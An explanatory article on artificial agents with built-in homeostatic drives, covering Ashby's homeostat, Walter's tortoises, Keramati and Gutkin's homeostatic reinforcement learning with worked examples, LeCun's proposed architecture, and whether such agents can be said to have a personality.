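# Artificial agents with built-in drives: how they learn, and whether they have motives or a personality

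## What a built-in drive is, and what would count as personality

A drive-based agent is a machine or program that acts to keep certain internal quantities, such as its battery charge, close to values that its designer chose. The designer does not tell it how to do this, so it tries actions and repeats the ones that bring the quantities back towards those values. The idea comes from the study of animals, which must keep their blood sugar, water and temperature within narrow bounds. It passed from psychology into cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and feedback in animals and machines, and then into robotics and artificial intelligence. People who watch such machines readily describe them as they would a pet, for example as hungry, fond of the kitchen or a little timid. How accurate that description is depends on what the machine contains and how strictly one takes the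 words.

### A household robot with three needs

A robot that tidies a family's house might be designed to regulate its battery charge, its motor temperature and the amount of company it gets, measured as the minutes it has spent near a person during the past day. Each of these is an *internal variable*, a quantity inside the agent that its design requires it to regulate. Company qualifies because the count of minutes is inside the robot, even though the people are outside it. For each variable, the designers pick a *set point*, the value at which the robot should keep it, such as 80 per cent charge, 40 degrees Celsius and 120 minutes.

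A *drive* is a number that grows as the internal variables move away from their set points. Suppose the robot has vacuumed an empty house all morning. Its battery is down to 25 per cent, its motors are at 55 degrees, nobody has come near it since breakfast, and its drive is 12. The robot then charges at its dock for an hour, which leaves the battery full enough, the motors cool and the drive at 5. That fall of 7 is the *reward*, which the robot's learning algorithm is designed to maximize over time. Another hour of vacuuming might raise the drive from 5 to 8, for a reward of minus 3. These figures are arbitrary, and a real design needs a formula that combines the three gaps, each in a different unit, into one number.

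*Reinforcement learning* means learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. It produces a *policy*, a rule that gives the robot's action in each situation. In the first days the policy is close to random, and the robot is as likely to spin on the spot as to dock. Some weeks later it heads for the dock when its charge is low and for the living room when the family is in. Reward has to be considered over time because an action such as following a child upstairs uses charge at once but brings company only later.

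Some agents also have a *world model*, which predicts the results of an action. With one, the robot can work out at the bottom step that the climb will take 9 per cent of its battery and that only 8 per cent is left. Otherwise, it may have to run out of battery on the stairs several times before its policy changes.

### What the designer fixes and what experience adds

This robot's set points, and its rule for which readings count as good or bad, are *built-in*, meaning that the designer fixed them before learning started. Under the rule, a battery charge rising towards 80 per cent is good, and a motor temperature rising past 40 degrees is bad. Nothing that happens in the house changes the set points or the rule.

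The rest comes from experience. The robot has to learn that the metal plate in the hall restores charge, that the conservatory overheats the motors on sunny afternoons, and that the boy comes home at four. Objects also gain value through experience. The designers never mentioned the blue rug in front of the dock, but because the robot crosses it before every recharge, it eventually starts to move towards blue rugs. We can say it has come to like them, if "like" means only that it approaches them. An identical robot in the house next door, with a different floor and a noisier family, would come to like different things.

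The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby made much the same distinction in *Design for a Brain* (1952). He wanted to know what sort of mechanism could improve its own behaviour, and used a kitten near a fire as an example. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may paw at it, walk into it, or sit so far away that it stays cold. An experienced cat settles where its skin is neither too hot nor too cold, and moves when the fire flares or dies down. The cat was born with limits on its skin temperature and learned where to sit to stay within them.

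Ashby proposed calling behaviour adaptive if it keeps such "essential variables" within physiological limits. Blood sugar was one of his examples. Below about 0.06 per cent the tissues starve, above about 0.18 per cent other harm follows, and adrenaline, appetite, insulin and the kidneys all work to keep it between those levels. The household robot has a single target value, whereas Ashby described a permitted range, so an agent of his kind has nothing to correct while the variable stays within that range.

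A thermostat also regulates. Ashby was willing to call it goal-seeking in a modest sense, because it acts on the gap between the temperature and the setting, and the temperature follows when somebody changes the setting. Philosophers disagree on whether a thermostat wants anything, but it does not learn, because its maker fixed its response along with its goal. If its lever were fitted the wrong way round, it would keep heating a hot room until the gas ran out. By contrast, if the family moved the robot's dock to the other end of the house, the robot would do badly for a few days and then, if its learning worked, find the dock.

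### Drives in psychology and in early machines

In 1943 the American psychologist Clark Hull built a general theory of learning around drive. A bodily need produces a drive, and an action that reduces the drive becomes more likely the next time the animal is in that situation. Primary drives, such as hunger and thirst, are innate, but the animal learns its habits and its secondary drives. The usual example of a secondary drive is the human desire for money. The theory had trouble explaining behaviour that relieves no need, such as queuing for a roller coaster when fed, rested and comfortable. By Hull's logic, the household robot would have no reason to do anything while all three of its variables were at their set points.

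Alan Turing applied the idea to machines in a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*. He described a machine that starts with many gaps in its table of instructions. When it reaches a gap, it fills it with a random, tentative entry. A pain signal erases the tentative entries, and a pleasure signal makes them permanent. Turing fixed what the two signals meant, and the machine learned its instructions from them. However, the signals come from a human teacher. The machine learns to satisfy that teacher because it has no needs of its own, such as keeping a battery charged or holding a steady temperature.

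Ashby's own machine, the homeostat, had internal variables and no teacher. Each of its four units had a pivoted magnet on top and sent the other units a current proportional to how far its magnet was from the centre. These currents moved the other magnets. Depending on the strength and direction of the connections, the four magnets either settled at the centre or swung away from it. A stepping switch on each unit could change its connections. Each switch had 25 positions, with values Ashby took from a table of random numbers, so the four switches offered 390,625 combinations. While a magnet stayed within about 45 degrees of the centre, its switch did nothing. Once the magnet passed that limit, the switch kept stepping to new positions until the machine reached connections that brought the magnet back.

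In one test, Ashby ran a single unit connected to itself and reversed the connection by hand, which made the magnet unstable. The first new switch position happened to restore stability. When he reversed the connection again, three positions failed before a fourth worked. Ashby pointed out that an ordinary automatic pilot connected backwards to the ailerons would keep making every roll worse, whereas a homeostat in its place would start changing its connections once the roll grew too large.

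So the designer of the homeostat set the limits and the rule "change when you pass them", and the machine found its own connections by blind search. Whether to call this learning is partly a matter of taste. The homeostat kept whatever had worked last and stored nothing about what had failed, or about what had worked under earlier conditions. When Ashby tied two of the magnets together with a glass fibre, the machine found connections that were stable with the fibre in place. Those connections became unstable once he removed it, and the machine had no earlier ones stored to return to.

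William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, instead built machines that regulated their behaviour without learning. His two wheeled "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, date from about 1948. *The Design of M. Speculatrix* (Walter, 1953) describes their circuit, which had a photocell, a touch switch, two valves that stood for nerve cells, and two motors. In the dark, the steering motor turns the photocell and front wheel continuously while the tortoise creeps along. Moderate light stops the steering motor, and the tortoise drives toward the light at full speed. Stronger light restarts the steering motor at half speed, so the tortoise swerves away. A knock on the shell turns the amplifier into an oscillator, which makes the tortoise alternate between pushing and turning until it gets clear of the obstacle.

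Recharging required only a small addition to the design. The level of brightness that repelled a tortoise depended on its battery's charge, so a brightly lit hutch repelled a freshly charged tortoise and attracted a run-down one. TIME's *Science* column called the tortoises "happy beasties" that looked for dim light to bask in and bright light to feed by. These responses were all wired in from the start, and the tortoises did not get better at recharging with practice. Walter wanted to give the next model a memory, according to Nautilus' *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics*, and in 1951 Scientific American's *A Machine that Learns* presented a descendant called *Machina docilis*.

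The "fungus-eater" of the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda is an imaginary robot, used only in calculations and games, that collects uranium alone on a distant planet and fuels itself with wild fungi. The paper that introduced it is usually dated 1962, though Hokkaido University's *Hokkaido Report of Psychology* lists a version from August 1961. Toda and Miyamae (1967), in *The Theory and an Experiment on a Simple Fungus-Eater Game*, insist that collecting uranium is the robot's only goal. It has no feelings and no interest in survival as such, and it eats because fuel lets it collect more ore.

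In the simplest version, the robot travels along a chain of forks. At some forks it sees uranium on one path and a fungus on the other, and it can take only one. Let *p* be the probability that a stretch of road offers such a pair, and let *a* be the number of stretches that one fungus will fuel. A robot that always chooses fungus gains an average of *pa* units of fuel per stretch and burns one unit. If *pa* is below 1, its fuel store shrinks even if it always eats, so the best rule is to take uranium every time until the fuel runs out. If *pa* is above 1 and the robot has a fixed lifespan, the best rule is to eat until the store will last to the end, give or take one fungus, and take only uranium after that. If *a* is 3, for example, the best rule changes when *p* is one third.

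Here the designers set the goal and also worked out the rule, and the robot learned nothing. Toda and Miyamae wanted a standard to compare human planning against. In a harder version of the game, most of their students followed a clear rule of their own and kept to it even when the odds changed. But the two psychologists distrusted this result because the display apparatus was distracting and sometimes malfunctioned.

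The fungus-eater is useful for a different reason. It needs fuel only as a means to its goal, which is collecting uranium. The household robot's reward instead measures charge, temperature and company, so tidying earns reward only when it helps with one of them.

John Loehlin's program Aldous had already simulated a personality by 1968, when Jim Doran described experiments with a "pleasure-seeking automaton". What counted as pleasure was fixed in advance, as in Turing's machine. The automaton learned which actions led to more pleasure by acting in a simulated environment.

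### What personality means

Psychologists and researchers who study animal behaviour use "personality" to mean differences in behaviour between individuals that last over time and hold across situations. In everyday speech, the word usually refers to one person's character, especially a vivid one. For example, suppose one fish in a tank approaches an unfamiliar object sooner than the others. If it is also the quickest to do so next month, and the first to swim into open water, biologists will call it bold and count boldness as part of its personality, without claiming anything about what the fish experiences.

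Because the definition concerns differences, a single robot cannot satisfy it. One needs a group. Suppose twenty household robots go to twenty homes, and their makers log how many minutes each spends near people every day. Some of the variation in the log lies between robots, because one averages 150 minutes and another 40. The rest lies within each robot, because Tuesdays differ from Sundays. *Repeatability* is the share that lies between individuals:

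repeatability = variance between individuals ÷ (variance between individuals + variance within individuals)

If the variance between robots is 300 and the variance within them is 100, repeatability is 300 ÷ (300 + 100), or 0.75, and knowing which robot it is lets us predict fairly well how it will behave tomorrow. If all twenty robots have the same average and vary only from day to day, repeatability is close to zero, however large that variation is.

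A high figure is not enough to show personality, because each robot in this example has lived in only one house. The robot that logs 150 minutes may simply belong to a large family. To find out, the makers would have to swap the robots between houses and see whether the sociable one is still sociable in a quiet flat. They would also have to compare the robots when their batteries are equally full, and count only the remaining difference as personality, because any robot with an empty battery goes to its dock and ignores visitors, which is a passing state like hunger.

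None of this depends on where the difference came from. The designer may have given one robot a set point of 180 minutes of company and another a set point of 60. Two robots with the same set points may have learned different habits in different homes, or become different through chance during training. Any of these could produce a lasting difference, although most people would find the first case less interesting because the designer built the difference in.

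### Three separate questions

We need separate evidence to say that a robot learned to look after itself, that it has a character, and that it wants company, though it is easy to move from each claim to the next.

The first question is whether the agent learns to meet its needs, which an experimenter can answer by measuring its internal variables. These should stay closer to their set points after training than before, and closer than they would under random actions. Staying alive is not enough to show learning, because Walter's tortoises could find their way to the charger without it.

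Whether the agent behaves as if it had a personality is also measurable, but this requires comparing a group of agents over a longer period. Twenty robots that all learned the same good policy could pass the first test but would fail this one, because they would not differ from each other. An agent can also pass only this test. Two thermostats set to 18 and 22 degrees differ consistently for years and in any room, so they meet the definition if what a thermostat does counts as behaviour.

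Measurements of behaviour are much weaker evidence of whether the agent wants anything. According to Nautilus, Walter noticed that a tortoise in front of a mirror began "flickering, twittering, and jigging", and he remarked that in an animal one might accept such a display as evidence of some degree of self-awareness. The tortoise's circuit explains the display. It included a small pilot lamp that went out whenever the photocell picked up enough light. In front of the mirror, the photocell picked up the lamp's reflection, so the lamp went out. The reflection then disappeared, and the lamp came on again.

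## How reducing a drive becomes a reward

The household robot's drive figures were arbitrary because no formula produced them. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) gives a formula for the drive and proves that an agent that maximizes the resulting reward will also keep its internal variables as close as possible to their set points.

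The neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin were writing about animals. Physiologists already had models in which a shortage triggers a fixed correction, such as "go and eat", but these didn't explain how an animal learns to find food in an unfamiliar place. Reinforcement learning explains that, but somebody has to decide beforehand which outcomes are rewarding and by how much. Keramati and Gutkin combined the two by calculating the reward from the state of the body. In this approach, called *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, the reward is the movement of the internal variables towards their set points.

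### The drive as a distance

Let *g*₁ be the gap between an agent's first internal variable and its set point. The sign does not matter, so 3 units too many count the same as 3 units too few. Let *g*₂ be the gap for the second variable, and so on. The drive is then

*d* = (*g*₁ⁿ + *g*₂ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*)

The exponents *n* and *m* are free parameters, chosen by whoever builds the model. If both are 2, this is Pythagoras's formula, and the drive is the straight-line distance between the agent's present state and its ideal state on a graph with one axis per variable. Keramati and Gutkin require *n* to be larger than *m*, and *m* larger than 1, because of how they want the agent to behave.

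The formula adds up the gaps without adjusting for their different units. In the household robot, 120 missing minutes of company would far outweigh 15 excess degrees in the motors. A designer therefore has to rescale the variables first, and the choice of scale determines how much each need counts. An earlier model by Konidaris and Barto gave each drive an explicit priority weight. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues left out such weights in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) because the behaviour is easier to analyse without them.

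Recent work still defines the reward as the fall in the drive. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) only multiplies it by a constant, which scales every reward equally and leaves the best policy unchanged.

Take an agent with two variables, food and water, each with a set point of 10, and let *n* and *m* both be 2. A meal adds 3 to food and does nothing to water. Its reward depends on the state in which the agent eats it:

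| Food and water before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | 6.325 | 3.606 | +2.72 |
| 9 and 8 | 2.236 | 2.828 | −0.59 |
| 4 and 2 | 10.000 | 8.544 | +1.46 |

In the first state the agent is hungry, and the meal closes half of the food gap. In the second it is nearly full, and the meal takes it from 1 unit below its ideal food level to 2 units above. In the third it is as hungry as in the first but also very short of water. Most of its distance from the ideal state now comes from the lack of water, which food doesn't reduce, so the meal is worth about half as much as in the first state. The agent would therefore come to approach this meal when it is hungry and avoid it when it is nearly full.

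The reward then goes to an ordinary learning algorithm. The agent stores an estimate of what each action is worth in each situation. If its estimate for eating was 1 and the reward was 2.72, it raises the estimate by some fraction of the difference. The situation has to include the agent's internal readings as well as its location. Otherwise the agent would average the good meal in the first state with the bad one in the second and learn that eating in the kitchen is always worth about 1.

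With repetition, some of the meal's value also passes back to whatever reliably comes before it. The blue rug in front of the robot's dock gains its value this way. Keramati and Gutkin think this repairs a weakness in Hull's theory, which could not explain well how money or a light that signals food comes to motivate an animal when neither reduces a drive by itself.

### Why collecting this reward keeps the agent near its set points

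Reinforcement learning algorithms add up future rewards, usually at a discount. They multiply a reward one step ahead by a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, a reward two steps ahead by γ², and so on. Let *d*₀ be the drive at the start, *d*₁ the drive after one step, and so on. The discounted total is

total = (*d*₀ − *d*₁) + γ(*d*₁ − *d*₂) + γ²(*d*₂ − *d*₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice, once at the end of a step with a minus sign and once at the beginning of the next step with a plus sign and one more γ. For *d*₁ the two terms are −*d*₁ and +γ*d*₁, which together make −(1 − γ)*d*₁. Doing the same for all the others gives

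total = *d*₀ − (1 − γ)(*d*₁ + γ*d*₂ + γ²*d*₃ + …)

The agent cannot change *d*₀, because that is its drive at the start. The long bracket is the discounted sum of all its later drives, so it grows with every step that the agent spends away from its set points. Since 1 − γ is positive, the agent can raise the total only by shrinking the bracket. The policy that earns the most reward is therefore the one that deviates least from the set points. The total can never exceed *d*₀, because a drive is never negative.

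Suppose two routes both take an agent from a drive of 6 to 0 in three steps. On the first route the drive goes 6, 2, 2, 0, and on the second it goes 6, 9, 9, 0. With γ at 0.9, the first route earns a total discounted reward of 5.62 and the second earns 4.29, so the agent learns to take the first.

Without discounting, γ is 1, the bracket drops out, and both routes earn exactly 6, because the drives in between cancel and only the first and last states count. Such an agent would have no reason to prefer a comfortable route to a nearly fatal one if both ended in the same state. The deviations still add up to 4 on one route and 18 on the other, so maximizing reward is no longer the same problem as minimizing deviation. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an agent has to discount to stay stable. Very light discounting is enough in principle, but at a γ of 0.99 the better route earns only 0.14 more,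 and a learner could easily miss that difference in noisy experience.

Their proof assumes that every path ends at the set point, where the drive is zero. The result also holds for endless paths if the drives stay within some limit, because discounting shrinks the distant terms toward zero. Laurencon and colleagues proved the same result for continuous time. But if a designer trains an agent on rewards from fixed stretches of time and ignores what comes afterwards, the last drive in each stretch keeps its full discounted weight instead of a fraction 1 − γ of it. With γ at 0.9, that is ten times the weight it should have, and the agent may accept higher drives along the way to end with a lower one.

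*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) mentions a connection with reward shaping, a technique in which a programmer adds extra reward for progress to speed up learning. The formula for the total implies that an agent given only a penalty of (1 − γ) times its drive after every step would have the same best policy as one rewarded for reducing its drive. Rewarding reductions adds a bonus for progress to that penalty.

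The proof is algebra that starts from a definition, and it cannot show whether animals calculate reward this way. One reviewer for the journal *eLife* objected that Keramati and Gutkin had built the result into their definition of drive, and that it held only within a theory that leaves out rewards such as sex. Keramati and Gutkin then added "within this framework" to the claim.

Another reviewer criticized the argument about discounting, which compares a safe path with one on which, for example, body temperature rises to 45 degrees and comes back down. An animal would die at 45 degrees. The reviewer thought that animals more plausibly discount because the future is uncertain. Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only explanation. They also added a simulation in which an agent starts 30 units from its set point with no prior knowledge and moves one unit up or down at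 a time. Because it is initially as likely to turn back as to go on, it soon revisits states where it was punished for moving away from the set point, and it becomes less likely to move away again. In a million trials it never went beyond 40 units, but among 100,000 such agents the largest deviation was 61 units. The simulation had no fatal limit, and an animal that dies at 50 units would have died in at least one of those runs.

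### Dose, deprivation, competing needs and risk

The formula's shape also determines how the reward changes with the size of a meal and the agent's state. Keramati and Gutkin derive four properties for an agent that is below its set points and receives something that affects only one variable.

In experiments where each pellet takes more lever presses than the one before, rats keep pressing for longer when the reward is bigger. The formula also gives a larger reward for a larger meal, but only up to the set point. For the agent with 4 units of food and 8 of water, the reward rises to 4.32 for a meal of 6 units and then falls. A meal of 12 units gives no reward, and a larger one is a punishment. In older models, which multiply the size of the meal by the level of hunger, the reward keeps rising in a straight line. Keramati and Gutkin therefore list the rise and fall among their testable predictions.

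Deprivation also raises the reward and, consistent with this, hungrier rats press for longer. This effect requires *n* to be larger than *m*. If food is the only unmet need and the exponents are equal, the drive equals the gap, so a meal of 3 is worth 3 whether the gap was 6 or 4. With *n* at 4 and *m* at 2, the drive is the square of the gap, so the same meal is worth 6² − 3² = 27 from a gap of 6, but only 4² − 1² = 15 from a gap of 4.

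The exponents in the table were equal, but the shortage of water still made the meal's reward depend on hunger. With 6 units of food and 8 of water, the same meal earns 2.24 instead of 2.72. Laurencon and colleagues worked out that, with equal exponents, the effect reverses above the set point, where the agent loses more by eating the further over it already is.

A second need lowers the reward for satisfying the first, as in the last row of the table. Keramati and Gutkin note that animals short of calcium lose their appetite for phosphorus, and that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. This property requires *m* to be larger than 1. If *m* were 1, the drive would be a plain sum with one term per need, and the water term would cancel out of the reward for eating. (The inequality for this property in the 2014 paper has the wrong sign, but the text beside it is correct.) When food is above its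 set point, the second need reduces the punishment for eating. With 9 units of food, the punishment for the same meal is 0.59 when the agent has 8 units of water but only 0.18 when it has 2, so a very thirsty agent has less reason to avoid overeating.

Finally, the agent avoids risk. Suppose again that the drive is the square of a single gap, and that the gap is 4. A guaranteed meal of 2 reduces the drive from 16 to 4, which gives a reward of 12. A coin toss between no meal and a meal of 4 gives a reward of either 0 or 16, which averages 8. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could choose between two compartments with the same average supply of energy, and it learned to prefer the one with the steadier supply. Unlike the other properties, this one also holds above the set point, because the drive curves upwards on both sides.

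The drive formula is weaker at explaining how people respond to risky losses. From the same gap of 4, a certain loss of 2 raises the drive by 20, while a coin toss between losing nothing and losing 4 raises it by 24 on average, so the agent again chooses the certain option. People often gamble to avoid a loss, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in their prospect theory. Yoshida and colleagues call the formula compatible with prospect theory, but it matches the theory only in its aversion to risky gains and its greater sensitivity to losses. The 2014 paper acknowledges that the formula does not capture how differently people treat risky gains and risky losses.

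The match with animal behaviour is only modest evidence for the theory, because Keramati and Gutkin chose the condition on the exponents to produce it. One reviewer argued that such free parameters undermine any claim to describe ideal behaviour, and another suspected fine tuning. Keramati and Gutkin replied that they had fitted the parameters to the first part of each experiment and then used them unchanged to predict the rest, and that the general patterns held for a wide range of values. A robot's designer can worry less about this, since the designer chooses the exponents as well as the set points.

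### Animals that overeat and take drugs

*eLife* rejected the first version of the paper. An editor had pointed out that people and many animals become obese, take drugs and do other things that upset the body's balance, which seemed to call the paper's basic assumption into question. Keramati and Gutkin appealed, and their revised version included a section on overeating.

In that section they add a term *T* to the reward for very palatable food, such as food loaded with sugar, fat or salt:

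reward = drive before − drive after + *T*

Because *T* does not depend on hunger, eating can still be rewarding when the agent is full. In their simulations, agents that began 50 units short settled at the set point when given ordinary food, and above it when given palatable food of the same nutritional content. If the drive is the squared gap between a single variable and its set point, and each meal adds *K* units, the agent behaves as though its set point were *T*/(2*K*) higher. With *K* at 3 and *T* at 12, an agent designed to keep its food level at 10 would regulate it around 12. Similarly, an engineer who gave the household robot a fixed bonus for each visit to the dock would in effect raise the set point of its battery.

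*T* has some biological support, since drugs that stimulate the brain's reward circuits can keep animals eating long after they have met their energy needs. But Keramati and Gutkin added the term by hand, so the formula describes overeating without deriving it from regulation. With a large enough *T*, it could fit almost any amount of overeating.

A different explanation, closer to the theory, is that an animal estimates what food will do to its internal state. It must do so, because food is rewarding as soon as the animal tastes it, well before digestion has changed that state. In a 1969 experiment, thirsty pigeons learned to peck a key for water by mouth, but not for the same amount delivered straight into the stomach, where they could not taste it. The estimate can be wrong, as with saccharin, which is sweet but supplies no energy. Maximizing reward therefore minimizes deviation only if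 the estimates are right on average.

The 2014 paper only suggests that a set point that rises with experience would look like drug tolerance. According to Yoshida and colleagues, a later version of the model with shifting set points reproduces escalating cocaine use and relapses that depend on the dose. Shifting set points let the theory explain more, but they also make it harder to say what behaviour would count against it. They don't help explain an agent whose designer has permanently fixed the set points. Keramati and Gutkin admit that rewards with no regulated variable behind them, such as novelty, remain a challenge.

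### When the agent knows its own dynamics

So far, the agent has had to eat a meal to learn how the meal affects it. Yoshida and colleagues note that most earlier studies used agents like this. The agent had no model of how its internal variables and surroundings change, or of where the resources are, and had to learn a policy that accounted for all of this by trial and error.

If it knows all three, it faces a problem of *optimal control*, the branch of mathematics that finds the best sequence of actions for a system whose behaviour is known. It no longer needs a reward, because it can minimize the drive directly. Let *J*(*s*) be the smallest discounted sum of future drives that the agent can achieve from state *s*, and let *s*′ be the state that it predicts an action will lead to. Then

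*J*(*s*) = the minimum over all actions of [*d*(*s*′) + γ*J*(*s*′)]

Each action's score is the drive in the state it leads to, plus the discounted score of the best next action, with lower scores being better. Laurencon and colleagues use the continuous-time form of this equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation.

Suppose our agent has 7 units of food and 2 of water, with both set points still at 10. It is beside a meal that supplies 3 units, and one step away is a pool where it can drink 8 units in one step. Walking uses up no food or water. If the agent eats, walks and then drinks, its drive after each step is 8, 8, 0. If it walks, drinks, walks back and then eats, its drive is 8.54, 3, 3, 0. With γ at 0.9, the discounted sum of its drive is 15.2 for the first plan and 13.7 for the second, so the agent should drink first. An agent that only maximized its next reward would eat first.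 An agent that learned by trial would have to try both orders before it could tell which was better.

In this problem, the agent minimizes a quantity that depends only on its internal variables, but it acts mostly on its surroundings. It has to go to the pool to bring its water level to 10, because it cannot set the level directly. Sometimes the best path increases the deviation at first. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever, which raises body temperature above its normal level but helps the body fight an infection and so reduces the total deviation over time. An agent can also reduce the total deviation by preparing for a disturbance it foresees, such as a cold night.

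Laurencon and colleagues point out that in the 2014 model, the internal state does not change while the agent is idle, so an agent that reached its set point could stop there forever. A real battery drains and a real animal gets hungry even at rest, so how the internal state changes over time matters even when an agent is idle. The agent built by Laurencon and colleagues is given its drive function but has to learn from experience how its internal state changes.

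Yoshida and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, in which the agent can predict how its internal state will change, much as we can predict when we will next be hungry, but has no information about the outside world. A new household robot would be in roughly this position, because its makers can program in how fast its battery drains but not where the stairs are in its owner's home.

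## Proposed designs that join a world model to fixed drives

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an agent that learns a world model mostly by watching and uses it to keep a fixed measure of its own discomfort low. He noted that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while a self-driving system may need thousands of trials just to learn to slow down for a bend. His explanation is that the teenager can already predict what happens to a car that takes a bend too fast.

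LeCun (2022) describes this agent in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* but does not build it. He calls it a position paper and says that almost all of its ideas already existed and that he is proposing a way to combine them.

### The parts of LeCun's agent

The *perception* module estimates the current state of the world from camera images and other sensor readings. For the household robot, the estimate might be "in the kitchen, charge at 30 per cent, child on the stairs", expressed as a long list of numbers. The *world model* fills in what the sensors miss and predicts the state that would follow from a proposed action. It must be able to predict several outcomes of the same action, because the child may or may not move.

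The *cost* module turns a real or predicted state into a single number, which LeCun calls energy and compares to discomfort. One part of this number is the designer-fixed *intrinsic cost*, which measures the discomfort in that state. The other part is a prediction of future intrinsic cost, made by a learned *critic*.

The *actor* proposes sequences of actions and sends the chosen ones to the motors. The *short-term memory* stores states and their costs. The *configurator* adjusts all the other modules to suit the task, for example by making perception more sensitive to small objects when the robot is looking for a lost earring.

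LeCun suggests that a robot's intrinsic cost could rise when its battery is low, when it is exposed to dangerous heat, or when there is too much force on its limbs. The cost could fall when the robot stands up, meets something new, visibly affects its surroundings, or receives praise. Only some of these drives have a set point. A robot can keep its battery full, but LeCun does not specify how much praise is enough. His fixed drives are therefore a broader group than those of Keramati and Gutkin, which all measure distance from a set point.

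The cost module multiplies each drive's cost by a weight and adds up the results:

intrinsic cost = *u*₁ × (cost of drive 1) + *u*₂ × (cost of drive 2) + …

The critic has a similar sum. In a plain sum with fixed weights, charging the battery lowers the total by the same amount whether or not the robot also lacks company. To make the needs interact, as they do in Keramati and Gutkin's model, a designer could put that model's whole formula inside a single term of LeCun's sum.

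### One planning cycle

A planning cycle starts when the perception module estimates the current state and the cost module computes its cost. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the state after each one, and the cost module scores the predicted states and adds up the scores. The actor then changes the sequence to lower the total, and the simulation runs again. Once the actor finds a sequence with a low total, the robot carries out only the first action or first few actions in that sequence. The memory stores the states and costs, and the cycle starts again with new sensor readings.

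Engineers call this *model-predictive control* and have used it for decades, usually with a model and a cost function they wrote themselves. Replanning after every step limits the damage from a bad prediction. If somebody has shut the door to the hall, the robot can discover this on the way and replan.

Suppose the robot's battery is getting low, and it can either carry on working or walk to the charger. The costs here are invented:

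| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on working | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Walk to the charger | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

An agent that looks one step ahead compares 1 for working with 2 for walking to the dock, and keeps working because 1 is lower. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares 3 with 4 and also keeps working. An agent that looks three steps ahead compares 7 with 4 and goes to recharge. The short-sighted agents will also head for the dock eventually, but by then they may not have enough charge to reach it.

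With only two plans, the actor can compare them. All of LeCun's modules are *differentiable*, so if the actor has to choose something continuous, such as the speed of each wheel, it can calculate how much the total cost would change if it made each action slightly faster or slower. It can then adjust the whole plan to lower the cost. LeCun acknowledges that this may fail where the cost jumps suddenly, as it would at the top of a staircase. The actor would then have to search through separate options, which is slower.

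Planning also occupies the agent's only world model, so the agent can plan just one task at a time. LeCun therefore adds a faster mode, in which a policy picks an action directly from the current state. The agent trains this policy to reproduce the actions it chose by planning. After some weeks of planned trips to the dock, the robot could go there out of habit, without simulating the trip.

### How the critic learns

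Looking further ahead takes more computation, and predictions usually get worse with distance. A trained critic lets the agent look less far.

Each time the cost module scores a state, the memory stores the time, the state and the intrinsic cost. To train the critic, the agent retrieves a state and the intrinsic cost from a later time, then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and that later cost. Suppose the critic has to predict the cost two steps ahead, and the robot once kept working and stored costs of 1, 2 and 4. Given the state at step 1, the critic should predict 4. If it predicts 1, the squared error is 9, and training moves the prediction towards 4. From a trip to the charger, the critic learns to predict 0 for the state one step into the trip.

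The robot can now simulate one step and add the critic's prediction. Working scores 1 + 4 = 5 and walking scores 2 + 0 = 2, so it chooses the lower score and goes to recharge. The choice depends on how far ahead the critic predicts. If the critic were trained to predict only one step ahead, working would score 1 + 2 = 3 and walking 2 + 2 = 4, and the robot would keep working. LeCun mentions that the critic could instead predict a discounted sum of all later costs.

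The memory can hold states that the world model only predicted, so the robot could learn that a low battery on the stairs leads to trouble without having been stranded there. But if its world model overestimates how long the battery lasts, the critic will learn the same mistake.

LeCun also wants the critic to include goals the designer never wrote down, such as one inferred from watching an expert. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), lecture notes on the architecture, treats changes in the critic as the influence of culture, norms and other people. In this way, a robot might pick up its owners' dislike of wet floors while its intrinsic cost stayed the same.

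LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside interference may change the intrinsic cost, because the agent could otherwise drift towards bad behaviour. But he also lets the configurator set the weights in the sum. If it set the battery's weight to zero, the battery term would remain as the designer wrote it but have no effect on any plan. LeCun warns that complicated adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the basic drives hard to control, including any that serve as safety limits, and he would rather let the configurator make such adjustments to the critic. A designer could also set a minimum weight for the battery.

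### Byrnes's two subsystems

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes the human brain in similar terms in *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his online series on brain-like AI (Byrnes 2026, last revised in January). He divides the brain by whether each part has to learn its job. The *learning subsystem* takes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex and the cerebellum. Its outputs are random at first and become useful with experience. The *steering subsystem*, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, contains instincts and reactions that the genes specify.

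The steering subsystem sends rewards to the learning subsystem, and Byrnes uses differences in these rewards to explain how similar learning algorithms can produce very different animals. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, while a human's might reward gaining status. He admits that this is oversimplified. In LeCun's terms, the steering subsystem corresponds to the intrinsic cost, and the learning subsystem corresponds to the world model, the actor and the critic.

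The steering subsystem can also act by itself. Byrnes cites a circuit in the mouse brainstem that detects birds and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run away. A mouse that had to learn this by trial and error would probably be killed before it learned. LeCun's intrinsic cost only scores states, so a robot that must never overheat would need a separate reflex, such as a switch that cuts power to a hot motor.

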